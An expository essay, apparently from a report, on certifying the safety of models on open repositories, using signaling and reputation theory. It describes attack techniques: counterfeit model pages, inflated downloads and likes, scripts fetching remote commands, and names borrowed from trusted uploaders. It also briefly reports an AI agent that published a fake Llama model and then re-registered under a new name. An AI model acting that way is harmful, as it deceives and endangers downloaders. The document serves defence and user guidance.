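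Charging downloaders also has a drawback, since Stahl and Strausz (2017) found that markets are more transparent when sellers pay for certification than when buyers do. Sellers buy certificates to show their quality to everyone, while a certifier paid by buyers earns more if the market stays opaque enough that buyers need inspections. The clinics' pool should therefore insist on publishing the results, even though outsiders will benefit from them.

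Clinics also have little reason to pay for tests of serious misuse, because that misuse mostly harms other people. Governments or charities would probably have to fund these tests.

A repository that pays for audits has a conflict of interest too, because it may not want to lose a popular model. It could put the money into a pool and let a separate body assign auditors at random and order repeat tests. If that body repeated one audit in five, as in Gujarat, the total cost would rise by about a fifth.

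## Choosing the label and predicting who will seek it

A certifier with honest auditors still has to decide what to charge, how strict to be and what to display on the model page, and these choices affect who applies. An audit may work well while only careful uploaders pay for it, then fail once careless ones apply in the hope of passing.

### When a certificate separates safe models from unsafe ones

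Employers can see a job applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) showed that education can reveal productivity only if productive people need less money, time and effort overall to get it. If everyone needed the same amount, everyone would respond to the offered wages in the same way, and employers would learn nothing.

In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, whatever their education. An amount *y* of education costs a less productive worker *y* and a more productive one *y*/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least an amount *r* and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers won't bother if 2 − *r* is below 1, and more productive ones will if 2 − *r*/2 is above 1. Both conditions hold when

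1 < *r* < 2.

Any requirement in this range sorts the workers perfectly, but a requirement of 1.9 costs each productive worker 0.4 more than one of 1.1. Sorting can leave productive workers worse off than if nobody signaled. If nine workers in ten are productive and nobody signals, everyone earns 1.9. With a requirement of 1.1, productive workers keep 1.45 after paying for their education.

Every uploader pays the same fee per audit, but safe models pass more often. Suppose each attempt costs 15, and the audit passes 95% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. A safe uploader then pays about 16 on average for each pass, and an unsafe one pays 150. If downloaders value a certified model at 100 and an uncertified one, which they assume is unsafe, at 40, then passing earns the uploader an extra 60, which is enough to attract safe uploaders but not unsafe ones.

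The dental firm, if it publishes its model whatever the result, expects

0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 40 − 15 = 82,

which is more than the 75 it could earn from its closed service. Its careless rival expects

0.10 × 100 + 0.90 × 40 − 15 = 31,

which is less than the 40 he gets without applying. The firm therefore stays on the repository, the rival doesn't apply, and every certified model is safe. Downloaders are slightly too harsh on the rest, which include 25 safe models that failed by mistake.

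### How many false passes the scheme can survive

Unsafe uploaders start applying when the false pass rate exceeds 25%, because a certificate is initially worth 60 to them and an attempt costs 15, which is 25% of 60. Just above that rate, only some of them apply, because each one who passes lowers the value of a certificate until another would gain nothing by trying. The table shows a safe uploader's expected payoff if all safe uploaders apply, assuming there are 500 safe and 500 unsafe uploaders.

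| False pass rate | Unsafe uploaders who apply | Value of a certified model | What a safe uploader expects | Does the dental firm stay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 100 | 82 | Yes |
| 28% | About 200 | 94 | 76 | Barely |
| 30% | About 320 | 90 | 72.5 | No |
| 40% | All 500 | 82 | 65 | No |

At 40%, the audit certifies 475 safe models and 200 unsafe ones. The firm expects about 65, so it leaves despite the scheme. Once other safe uploaders do the same, downloaders stop valuing the certificate, and nobody has a reason to pay for it.

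A higher fee can make up for a mediocre audit, within limits. At a false pass rate of 30%, a fee of 20 would deter the rival, whose expected gain from applying is 18, and leave the firm with 77. But the firm won't pay more than 22, so once the false pass rate exceeds about 37%, any fee high enough to deter the rival would also deter the firm.

If the repository paid for the audits instead and the false pass rate were 10%, every unsafe uploader would apply, and 50 would pass. About one certified model in ten would be unsafe, but the firm would expect to gain about 92 rather than 82. If the repository took a deposit of 15 and returned it to uploaders who pass, the rival would stay away and the firm would seldom lose its deposit. Forfeited deposits should not go to the auditor, who would then profit from failing models.

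Certification can also make safe uploaders worse off, as in Spence's example. If 80% of models are safe and everyone publishes, an unmarked model is worth 88. Once downloaders treat a missing certificate as a warning, a safe uploader has to buy one and expects only 82. Downloaders still benefit, because they can avoid the unsafe 20%.

### Why silence should look bad

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in another paper that year, argued that buyers should become suspicious of silent sellers on their own.

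Suppose models have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and downloaders value each model at its score. Uploaders can prove their scores for free or stay silent, but they can't lie. If everyone stays silent, downloaders value every model at 50, so everyone with a score above 50 does better by publishing it. The unpublished scores then average 25, so everyone above 25 publishes too. This continues until only the uploader with the lowest score has nothing to gain by publishing.

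The process stops earlier if proof costs money. Long (2023) calculates the stopping point in *The Market for Lemons and the Regulator's Signalling Problem*. If a certificate costs 10, uploaders with scores of 20 or more buy it, and the rest are worth 10 on average. An uploader with a score of exactly 20 gets 10 with or without a certificate. At a fee of 25, only the top half buy certificates, and above 50 nobody does.

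Long also considers a certificate that shows the true score about 77% of the time and a random number otherwise. All but the very worst sellers will buy it for about 21, because a low-quality seller may get a flattering number. The certifier earns about 64% more than it could by selling accurate certificates. A repository should therefore set the required accuracy itself.

### Why silence often goes unpunished

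Well-known open-weight developers disclose much less than this theory predicts. Casper and colleagues looked for five kinds of safety work in the documentation of ten widely downloaded language-model families from 2025 and six image and video models, most of them known for their use in deepfakes.

| Safety work | Language-model families that mention it (of 10) | Image and video models that mention it (of 6) |
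|---|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 | 2 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 | 0 |
| Tracking its provenance | 0 | 0 |

The documentation for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 has only one to three sentences on selecting data, while IBM's Granite 3.3 documentation has a whole section. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported tests after tampering. The documentation for DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE-Deep, Llada-8B and GLM-4.5 mentions none of the five, yet each was its organisation's most downloaded model of the year.

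People downloaded these models despite the developers' silence, but that silence doesn't prove the developers did nothing, as NVIDIA's unreported signing shows. Nobody has a very good way to make models resist tampering, so developers may have had little to report. Casper and colleagues also left out separate safety tools, such as the filters that Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA publish alongside their models.

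Users can't infer from an uploader's silence that a model tested badly, because the uploader may never have tested it. Suppose that 40% of the 1,000 uploaders have tested their models, and the 200 with good results publish them. Of the 800 silent models, 300 are safe, so a silent model is worth 62.5 on average. An uploader with a bad result can hide among the 600 who never tested and get 62.5 instead of 40. Some silent uploaders may not have thought about risk at all. In the *RiskRAG* study, developers said that they usually concentrated on the technical parts of documentation and often overlooked the risks. Many would presumably fill in a section on risks if a form prompted them.

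Disclosure also pays less when downloaders don't notice it. Suppose a share *a* of downloaders look for certificates, and the others value every model at the average of 70. A certified model is then worth 70 + 30*a* and an uncertified one 70 − 30*a*. Even with a false pass rate of 10%, the firm expects only

55 + 27*a*,

so it stays only if at least 74% of downloaders pay attention. A certifier with an excellent audit could still lose the firm because the label is hard to find.

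Uploaders who disclose can choose what to mention. The dental firm would rather advertise its 94% refusal rate for plain harmful requests than its 61% rate for misleading ones. Downloaders could assume the worst about every missing number only if they knew which numbers to expect. A certificate with a fixed list of items makes omissions obvious.

### Warranties, bounties and published training data

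An uploader can signal safety without a certificate, provided that the signal costs an unsafe uploader more.

A warranty meets this condition because the maker of a sound product expects to pay fewer claims. But a customer could fine-tune away the dental model's refusals and then demand compensation for a harmful answer. The firm could limit the warranty to clinics that run the certified files unaltered and can prove it with hashes. That would suit a company that sells support contracts, but it would not compensate a stranger harmed by a misused copy. A warranty from an anonymous hobbyist is also worth very little.

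A bounty is a promise to pay anyone who finds a serious flaw. Suppose the dental firm and its rival each offer 20, and testers find such a flaw in 5% of safe models and 80% of unsafe ones. Downloaders value a model at 40 if testers find a flaw and at 100 otherwise. After paying any bounty, the firm expects 96 and the rival 36, so the rival is better off offering nothing. But if testers find flaws in only 20% of unsafe models, the rival expects 84 and will offer a bounty too. Few people will test a model with 40 downloads, so a bounty on it is almost no evidence that it is safe. Testers also need permission to look for flaws. Casper and colleagues report that many open developers take part in bounty schemes, but some large ones don't consistently protect good-faith testers from legal action.

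A developer with something to hide has more to lose by publishing its training data. Outsiders can search the data for planted examples or material on dangerous pathogens, so publication is better evidence about a model's dangerous knowledge than about its refusals. But careful developers may also keep data private to protect a commercial advantage or avoid copyright claims. Few downloaders could examine terabytes of text, and they would have to trust that the developer used this data and no other.

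A certificate is probably the best of these signals for the dental firm, because the auditor has to look for flaws even if nobody else does. A bounty is a useful addition for a popular model, since outside testers can keep looking after the audit ends.

### How people choose when quality is hidden

In their experiment on AI systems whose accuracy was hidden, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) also tested whether labels help people choose. They recruited 330 people online and gave each 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on loan applications and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Participants earned 30 coins for a correct answer and learned after each decision whether the answer was right.

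Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The researchers expected unaided people to be right about 55% of the time. Some participants faced three bad systems out of ten, others six and others nine. The selection changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good system and stick with it.

The researchers also varied what participants could see:

- With no disclosure, they saw only the systems' names.
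- With partial disclosure, they also saw an accuracy score. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones.
- With full disclosure, they also saw a score for data quality, which allowed them to identify every bad system. The researchers tested this only with nine bad systems, on 30 people. Each of the other six groups had 50.

| Bad systems out of ten | What participants saw | Chance that a random pick is good | Chance that a random pick with a high accuracy score is good | Extra coins per ten decisions, compared with no disclosure |
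|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Accuracy | 70% | 87.5% | 36 |
| 6 | Accuracy | 40% | 67% | 24 |
| 9 | Accuracy | 10% | 25% | 8 (could be chance) |
| 9 | Accuracy and data quality | 10% | 25%, but data quality identifies the good one | 91 |

With three bad systems, seeing the accuracy score led to about 1.2 more correct answers in every ten. Participants didn't delegate more often when they could see the score, but they chose better systems when they delegated. The gain shrank as bad systems became more common, partly because a high score was then a less reliable sign of a good system. With nine bad systems, even a system with a high score was right only about a third of the time on average, so participants would usually have done better by deciding for themselves.

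Under full disclosure, participants could always find a system that was right 90% of the time, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. This cost them an average of 147 coins each, nearly a fifth of what they would have earned by always delegating. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted the systems, but the experiment didn't test these explanations.

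The experiment is good evidence that an imperfect label can help people avoid bad products, but it tested accuracy, not safety. Participants who chose an inaccurate system lost coins and found out at once, whereas someone who downloads a model that helps scammers may lose nothing and never find out. The labels were also always truthful, and participants had to pass a test on the instructions before they started. Labels on a real repository would probably help less. Erlei and colleagues warn that people might underestimate risks to safety even with full disclosure.

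They recommend showing simple information where people choose, rather than in separate documents. On a repository, the label would go beside the download button and in search results, with a link to the full certificate.

### How the word "safe" affects trust

People may trust a reassuring label more than the check behind it justifies. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examines two tools presented as safer ways to load models. Keras, a popular library for building models, has an option called "safe mode", and Skops, from Hugging Face, stores simpler statistical models in a supposedly secure format. Both describe a model's structure as text instead of storing it as a program.

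The researchers found six previously unknown flaws that allowed a malicious file to run any code on the computer that loaded it. The loading programs turned text that was supposed to be harmless data back into working code without enough checks. In one case, Keras silently ignored the safe mode setting when it loaded an older type of file. The developers have fixed all six flaws, but many people still use old versions of Keras. Google's security team told the researchers not to rely on safe mode for this kind of protection and conceded that "safe mode" was "maybe a poor name".

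Several weeks after the flaws became public, Digregorio and colleagues also uploaded files that exploited them, with Hugging Face's permission. The site labelled two malicious Skops files "Safe" overall because none of its scanners could check that format. One scanner reported "No issue" and another "not a model". The site labelled harmless Keras models "Unsafe" when they contained a small custom function.

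The researchers then surveyed people who worked with machine learning, without telling them that the study was about security. The 53 respondents who had shared or loaded models rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would feel running short pieces of code.

| Setting | Average comfort with it off | Average comfort with it on | Worried about malicious code, off | Worried about malicious code, on |
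|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras: "safe mode" | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch: "weights only" | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

Four of the eight people who still worried with safe mode on were cybersecurity specialists. The larger increase in comfort with "safe mode" suggests that the name reassured people, but "weights only" may also have seemed riskier because the user has to get the code that defines the model from somewhere else. Some of the extra comfort was reasonable, since both settings block some attacks. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited participants through social media and professional contacts.

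In the same survey, 39 of the 53 respondents said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a site with security scanners, such as Hugging Face. A repository can avoid misleading them by naming the check and its result, for example "Two scanners found no known malware" or "Not checked: no scanner supports this format". It should never show a green tick when there is no result.

### Pass/fail labels and grades

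A pass/fail label is easy to see and understand, which matters if the dental firm needs 74% of downloaders to notice it. It is the natural choice for file checks, because even a small trojan makes a model unacceptable. It also suits a minimum standard, where the repository has to make a yes-or-no decision.

For refusals, a single pass mark gives uploaders no reason to improve a model that already passes. Suppose a model must refuse 50% of misleading requests to pass. The dental model refuses 61%, and the firm could raise this to 85% by spending 10. It would gain nothing from doing so under a pass/fail label, but it would make the improvement if a higher grade increased the value of adoption by 12. Grades also help people choose a model that suits their needs. A clinic that serves the public may want the highest grade, while a novelist may accept a lower one to avoid pointless refusals.

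The grades shouldn't be finer than the test can support. With 400 prompts per model, two equally safe models can easily differ by three percentage points, so grades only two points apart would often depend on chance. Three or four broad grades, with a link to the exact counts, are enough for most people.

If DeMarzo and colleagues are right, uploaders who can choose the format will prefer pass/fail, so a repository that wants grades will have to require them.

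### Voluntary and compulsory labels

When certification is voluntary, the decision to apply can itself indicate that a model is safe. At a fee of 15 and a false pass rate of 10%, the rival doesn't apply, so every certified model is safe. If the repository made everyone take the audit, 50 unsafe models would also pass, lowering the value of a certified model from 100 to 94. If the firm had to pay the fee, it would expect about 77, only just enough to keep it on the repository.

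A compulsory label prevents anyone from hiding a bad result by staying silent. Erlei and colleagues cite research on food, where makers of healthy products volunteered nutrition labels and makers of unhealthy ones often didn't. Compulsory labels revealed which products were unhealthy and changed what people bought. But when American hospitals had to publish their results, some providers avoided the sickest patients. An uploader might similarly drop a useful medical model because it would score worse than a model for writing poems.

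A compulsory test makes the most sense when it is cheap, when uploaders don't know how safe their models are, or when unsafe models mainly harm third parties. Automated refusal tests at $5 each would cost about $15 million for three million model pages, so a repository would probably require them only above a certain number of downloads. Expensive audits are better left voluntary for most models. Hobbyists can't afford them, so a rule that removed every unaudited model would drive out hobbyists with safe models along with careless uploaders.

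| Claim | Suitable label | Voluntary or compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Files safe to load | Pass, fail or not checked | Compulsory, with the repository running the scan |
| Measured refusal rate | A few grades, with counts | Compulsory automated test for popular models; voluntary full audit |
| No backdoor found | The methods used and their detection rate, without a grade | Voluntary |
| Harm limit after tampering | Pass/fail for a stated budget and kind of harm | Voluntary for most models; compulsory for the most capable |
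| Stated process | A list of the steps the auditor confirmed | Voluntary |

A repository can also require every uploader to state whether anyone has tested the model. This takes almost no effort and makes it harder for uploaders to claim that they left out a bad result by mistake. Some uploaders will lie, but auditors who register each test before it starts can expose those who hide an official audit.

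The audit has to become stricter as the label becomes more valuable. If the repository also ranked certified models higher in search results, a pass might be worth 90 instead of 60. The rival would then start applying at a false pass rate of about 17% instead of 25%.

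## Using downloads, likes and publisher names as evidence of safety

Most models have no safety certificate, so downloaders rely on the download count, the number of likes and the publisher's name on the model page. The publisher's name can be good evidence, because a publisher with a valuable reputation has a reason to protect it. Downloads and likes are much weaker evidence, and attackers can fake both.

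### How reputation can keep an uploader honest

An uploader with regular users may stay honest without an auditor if the future rewards of honesty are worth more than the gain from cheating once. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler made a classic version of this argument in 1981 about firms with repeat customers.

Suppose the dental firm earns 10 in each period that its users trust it. It could make a one-time gain of 60 by cheating, for example by skipping the safety work on its next version and claiming to have done it. Users who find out leave for good.

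The firm values a reward in the next period less than the same reward today, partly because it may not be in business by then. If each period counts 0.9 as much as the one before, its future rewards are worth

10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 10 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 90.

That is more than 60, so honesty is more profitable. If each period counts only 0.5 times as much as the one before, the future is worth 10 and cheating is more profitable. The two are equally profitable when this multiplier is about 0.86. A company that expects to sell dental software for years may well have a multiplier above that, while somebody who plans to abandon the account next week has one far below it.

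This assumes that users always find out immediately. If they find out with probability *q*, the firm loses 90*q* on average, so honesty pays only when *q* is more than two thirds. Delay also weakens the incentive to be honest, because if users take four extra periods to discover the problem, the firm keeps earning until then and the rewards it loses are worth only 59 today.

Reputation therefore works only if somebody notices a failure, traces it to the right uploader and makes sure others remember it. The four meanings of "safe" differ a good deal in how well they meet these conditions.

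| Meaning of "safe" | Do people notice a failure? | Can they trace it to the uploader? | How much reputation helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The files do not attack the computer | Often, once a security company or a victim investigates | To an account, but seldom to a person | A lot, if the uploader wants to keep the account |
| The model refuses harmful requests | Seldom, except when researchers test a popular model | Yes, if they have the exact files | A little, mostly for well-known publishers |
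| The model has no hidden behaviour | Rarely | With difficulty, because anyone earlier in the chain may have planted it | Very little |
| Nobody can easily turn the model to serious harm | They may notice the harm without learning that a model contributed to it | Rarely | Very little |

Even when people trace a failure, they may not remember it. A repository protects users by removing a malicious page, but later visitors can't learn from the incident unless somebody publishes what happened and connects it with the uploader's other accounts.

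A good reputation may also have little to do with safety. People remember whether a model wrote working code, because they saw the result. DeepSeek-R1's popularity, for example, is good evidence that people found it useful, but not that it reliably refuses harmful requests.

### Why newcomers bear the distrust

An uploader who can open a new account for free can escape a bad reputation. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick modelled a community whose members interact repeatedly and can return under a new name at any time. If newcomers received as much trust as established members, a cheat could change names after every fraud and lose nothing. Newcomers therefore have to "pay their dues" by accepting worse treatment until they build up a record. Friedman and Resnick showed that no other arrangement could produce substantially more cooperation while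 new names remained free.

The dental firm's figures show how heavy the dues can be. Suppose a new account earns nothing for its first *n* periods and 10 in each period after that. A cheat who starts again under a new name gives up

90 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

This is 58.6 after ten periods and 61.8 after eleven, so newcomers must go unrewarded for eleven periods, or most of a year if a period is a month, before a gain of 60 stops being worthwhile. Honest newcomers have to wait just as long, because downloaders can't tell them from returning cheats.

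Attackers can return quickly. In November, an AI agent that had published a fake Llama model was back under a new name within five hours, according to ThreatRoundup.

Downloaders can't solve the problem by trusting only old accounts, because an attacker can register accounts in bulk and leave them idle. TechRadar reports that 175 Hugging Face accounts hosted the 3,501 pages in the fake game-cheat campaign, and that most of the accounts dated from the previous year. All the pages appeared on a single day. An account's age is useful evidence only if its owner spent that time doing something hard to fake, such as maintaining models that other people relied on.

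### What downloads and likes measure

A download count measures requests for files, not the number of people who use a model. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the site counts requests for particular files, by default a small settings file called config.json, even when a computer asks only for the file's details and doesn't fetch it. A server that loads the dental model again every night can therefore add 30 downloads a month, while a hospital group that downloads it once and copies it to 500 computers adds one.

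This also makes the count easy to inflate. If config.json is one kilobyte long, fetching it 244,000 times takes less than 250 megabytes of traffic. The site may limit or filter repeated requests, but a downloader can't tell from the total how many were counted anyway.

Genuine downloads are limited evidence too. Someone who downloads a model, finds a trojan and deletes the file has still added to the count. Several researchers in *The Trust Paradox* waited for other people to adopt a model before trying it, so early downloads can also attract later ones. If the first thousand users all relied on somebody else to check the files, their downloads are no evidence that the files are safe.

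Requiring a minimum number of downloads would be a poor way to filter out unsafe models. The two models in the Malspark scan that contained a hidden Windows program had 1,488 and 458 downloads, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). A downloader who required at least 200 would have accepted both and rejected the great majority of harmless models, which have fewer.

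Likes require an account, but accounts are free. The best evidence on faked approval comes from GitHub, where users star software projects. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, Hao He and colleagues searched the site's records from 2019 to 2024 for unnatural starring patterns. They found that fake stars increased sharply in 2024 and that most of them promoted short-lived pages that spread malware. Some ordinary projects seemed to use them as well, but the boost lasted less than two months. The researchers inferred fraud from the accounts' behaviour and couldn't confirm each purchase.

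Attackers don't have to buy stars if they control enough accounts. TechRadar reports that the attackers in the game-cheat campaign traded about 340,000 GitHub stars among their own accounts, roughly 200 per project. A normal-looking star count doesn't show that a project is safe either. Help Net Security's *Yoba malware hides in fake desktop versions of ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes malicious GitHub projects that had no sign of faked stars but still appeared among Google's top results.

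### The fake Privacy Filter

On 7 May 2026, the top model on Hugging Face's trending list was an imitation of Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model for removing personal information from text. OpenAI had released the real model only in late April (The Hacker News, 2026), so many people were probably looking for it and few knew its page well.

The fake page reached about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, according to HiddenLayer, the security company that found it (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). That is nearly four downloads a second, roughly three times the average rate of gpt-oss-120b. HiddenLayer considers the numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated".

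The likes are the better evidence for this. Of the 667 accounts that liked the model, 504 had names made of a first name, a surname and three digits, 153 had an adjective, a noun and four digits, and only ten fitted neither pattern. Some real people choose such names, but it is very unlikely that 98.5% of the accounts would fit these patterns by chance. HiddenLayer published no similar breakdown of the downloads, so nobody outside Hugging Face can say how many were genuine, let alone how many people ran the malware.

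A careful visitor could have noticed that the account was called Open-OSS, whereas OpenAI publishes as openai. Unlike the real page, this one also told users to run a script. The script printed fake training output so that it appeared to be working, then fetched its real commands from a public text-sharing site. The attacker could therefore change the attack without editing the model page, and the page's version history would not have shown the change.

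HiddenLayer also found that some of the suspicious accounts followed another account, which had uploaded six malicious pages on 24 April. Most were named after well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. The pages used a nearly identical script that fetched commands from the same web address. The attacker made the connection easy to find by reusing the script, and a more careful attacker could have avoided doing so.

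### The counterfeit Qwen2 models

A second campaign, which began in September 2026, targeted people who run models on rented or company servers. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that the security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious pages from seven Hugging Face accounts. The pages offered what looked like small test versions of Qwen2. Anyone who allowed the accompanying code to run got a hidden program that mined cryptocurrency or, in some versions, let the attacker control the machine.

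The campaign's most downloaded page contained no model, and the site's scanners had not flagged it. By 28 October it had 28,412 downloads, out of just over 32,000 for the whole campaign. Pluto Security's researchers warn that download counts don't measure how many servers were infected, and the attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000. The researchers did see nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same time and stop six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened.

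The researchers discovered the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope then removed the linked accounts, but 19 new pages appeared within days. By the time Antipov's article came out, Hugging Face had blocked the main page, but a copy under another account was still available.

A counterfeit model can be dangerous even if it has few downloads. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a different counterfeit, which an individual researcher found in March. It had been downloaded only 108 times in three days. It consisted of a 10.2-kilobyte file that gave an outsider control of the computer. At 16 bits per weight, the file could hold about 5,000 weights, while even the smallest official Qwen2 model has around half a billion.

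### How far to trust an established name

Both counterfeits fooled people who looked at the model's name or popularity. Anyone who checked the publisher's account could have identified them within a minute, since neither came from OpenAI or the Qwen team. A full audit, at the $3,000 assumed earlier, would be a needlessly expensive way to find this out.

Established publishers also have more to lose. Suppose a publisher has twenty models, each earning 10 per period, and users would abandon all of them after a scandal over one. Cheating on one model would risk 1,800 for a gain of 60, so even a 4% chance of discovery would deter it. This protection disappears if the publisher cheats on all twenty at once, because the gain rises to 1,200 and the chance of discovery again has to exceed two thirds to deter it. But a large company is unlikely to plant trojans in all its models for a quick profit.

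A publisher doesn't have to give its real name to have a reason to protect its reputation. Downloaders of safety-stripped models favour a handful of accounts, some of them pseudonymous, and an account with over a thousand pages and millions of downloads is valuable to its owner.

A verified mark makes an established name easier to recognise. The repository confirms once that an account belongs to the organisation it names, and the mark then appears wherever that organisation publishes. This takes much less work than examining every model, but the mark is easy to mistake for evidence of safety. It only shows who controls the account, and a repository can verify a careless company as readily as a careful one, so downloaders still have to decide whether to trust the organisation.

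Attackers can also easily borrow a trusted publisher's name. One of the malicious models in the Malspark scan was called Mir2k/Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF. Huihui is a well-known uploader of abliterated models, but the account, shown before the slash, was Mir2k. Honest people who quantize models also put the original uploader's name in the title, so the borrowed name alone wasn't suspicious. In the Yoba campaign, each download contained a genuine program signed by OpenAI or Anthropic. The program loaded a malicious file placed beside it, which the signature didn't cover.

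A downloader who accepted only official accounts would avoid most counterfeits but lose much of what makes a repository useful. The student with the laptop, for example, needs a compressed model, and third parties make nearly all the GGUF versions of Qwen.

The cost to careful newcomers is larger and harder to see. If downloaders trusted the dental firm from the start, 10 in every period, including the present one, would be worth 100. After eleven unrewarded periods, the same stream is worth

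100 × 0.9¹¹ = 31.

The firm can earn 75 from its closed service, so it never joins the repository. In this example, reputation keeps the established publishers honest, but it depends on distrust that drives out a safe newcomer, just as hidden quality did. A hobbyist with no alternative would still publish but might wait months for a first user.

Reputation and certificates therefore suit different uploaders. Certification was worth 82 to the firm at a fee of 15 and a false pass rate of 10%, compared with the 31 it could expect by waiting. A well-known publisher gains less because people already trust it, but a certificate can still cover things that reputation seldom does, such as how the model handles misleading requests. Friedman and Resnick suggested an entry fee, or a pseudonym that each person could get only once. Either would reduce the need to distrust newcomers, but a fee large enough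 to deter someone seeking a gain of 60 would also deter most hobbyists.

### How to read a model page

A clinic or a student can go through these steps in about ten minutes. They are most useful against counterfeits and malicious files.

1. Find the developer's own website and follow its link to the model. Don't start from a search engine or the trending list. Check the account name before the slash, letter by letter.
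2. If the model is a derivative from someone else, look at what that account has published before and whether people have used it over a long period. Ignore the account's age. Be suspicious if all its pages appeared on the same day.
3. Compare the counts with the age of the page. A huge total on a page that is a day old is a warning unless the publisher is famous. If the site lists the accounts that liked the model, see whether their names follow a pattern.
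4. Check that the files are large enough. A model with 8 billion parameters should take up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, or a little over 4 at 4 bits. If there are no weights, leave.
5. Don't run a script or allow a model's own code just because the instructions ask for it. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, identify this as a critical danger on Hugging Face and similar sites. The usual setting is called trust_remote_code. Some genuine models need it, in which case somebody competent should read the code first.
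6. Open the version history and see what changed recently. The Mir2k models became more dangerous after most people had downloaded them. Save the exact version you checked, and make your software load that one.
7. Look for safety results that name this version, and compare the file hashes if there is a certificate. If there are no results, treat the model as untested, however popular it is.

A page that passes the first six steps may be good enough for the student. The clinic also has to know how its assistant answers a frightened patient. If nobody has published test results on that, the clinic should run the tests itself or pay someone to run them.

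## Setting the repository's rules

A repository decides what a model page shows, who can download the files and whether the page stays online, so its rules can affect uploaders who would never apply for a certificate. The mildest rules only change what downloaders know. Harsher rules reduce adoption of uploaders' models, including safe models that the repository misjudges, and give uploaders a reason to move to another site.

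### From a warning to a ban

Suppose the repository runs an automated refusal test on every model and puts a warning on those that fail. The test catches 80% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. In the running example, 475 of the 575 models without a warning would be safe, so a model without a warning would be worth about 90 and one with a warning about 44. The dental firm would expect 87, well above the 75 from its closed service, and its careless rival would expect 53 instead of 70.

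Each test costs $5, so warnings are a cheap way to keep the firm from leaving. The rival can avoid a warning by training his model on the test's prompts or by moving to a site that doesn't test. Warnings also attract people who want a model without refusals.

Required documentation does less by itself. The firm can fill in a form about safety tests from its own records, but the rival can quickly copy the firm's answers. The form becomes useful if the repository repeats some of the tests and removes models whose uploaders lied. Suppose a false claim raises the value of the rival's model from 70 to 85, and he loses the full 85 if the repository checks the claim. Lying then leaves him worse off on average if the repository checks more than about 18% of claims.

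Access conditions make people log in, accept terms or wait for approval, and they reduce the adoption of safe models too. If a fifth of would-be users give up, a model known to be safe brings the firm 80 instead of 100. If more than a quarter give up, the firm does better with its closed service. Asking people to accept terms takes the repository almost no work, but it stops few of them. Reviewing applicants takes much more. If 1% of gpt-oss-120b's three million monthly downloads came from new applicants, reviewing them at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours a month. One approved person can also upload a copy without the conditions.

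Licence terms are no easier to enforce. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, mention allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

A repository can also leave a model online but keep it out of search results and the trending list. If half of a model's users would have found it there, a model known to be unsafe brings its uploader 20 instead of 40. The filter is easy to run, but somebody has to label the models. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes a "Not For All Audiences" tag, set in the model card, for violent and sexual content. An uploader can get around the filter by leaving the tag off or posting a direct link on a forum.

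Removal cuts a model's adoption on the site to zero. A safe uploader loses up to 100 if the repository removes their model by mistake, so someone has to read each case and hear appeals. At 20 minutes per page, 10,000 pages would take one person nearly two years.

In May 2025 Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people, after pressure from its payment processors. It gave uploaders a short notice period before removing the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organised on Discord, a chat service, to save the models and upload them to Hugging Face. A notice period is fair to honest uploaders, but it also gives everybody else time to copy the models.

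A ban removes all of an uploader's models and the reputation attached to the account. It is a heavy penalty for an established publisher, who already has the most reason to behave, and almost no penalty for someone who can open a new account the same day.

### What the repositories forbid

The main repositories draw their lines in different places.

| Site | A rule it has announced or applied | Treatment of safety-stripped models |
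|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Forbids content designed to break into systems or generate malicious code | Hosts thousands and has removed at least one |
| Ollama | Disabling malicious pages on Hugging Face does not remove copies from Ollama's separate library | Offers Dolphin, a popular family of uncensored models, through a single command |
| ModelScope | Removed accounts linked to the counterfeit Qwen2 models | China's 2023 rules on generative AI focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights |
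| Civitai | Bans models that imitate real people | Refusals matter less here, because the site mostly hosts image models |

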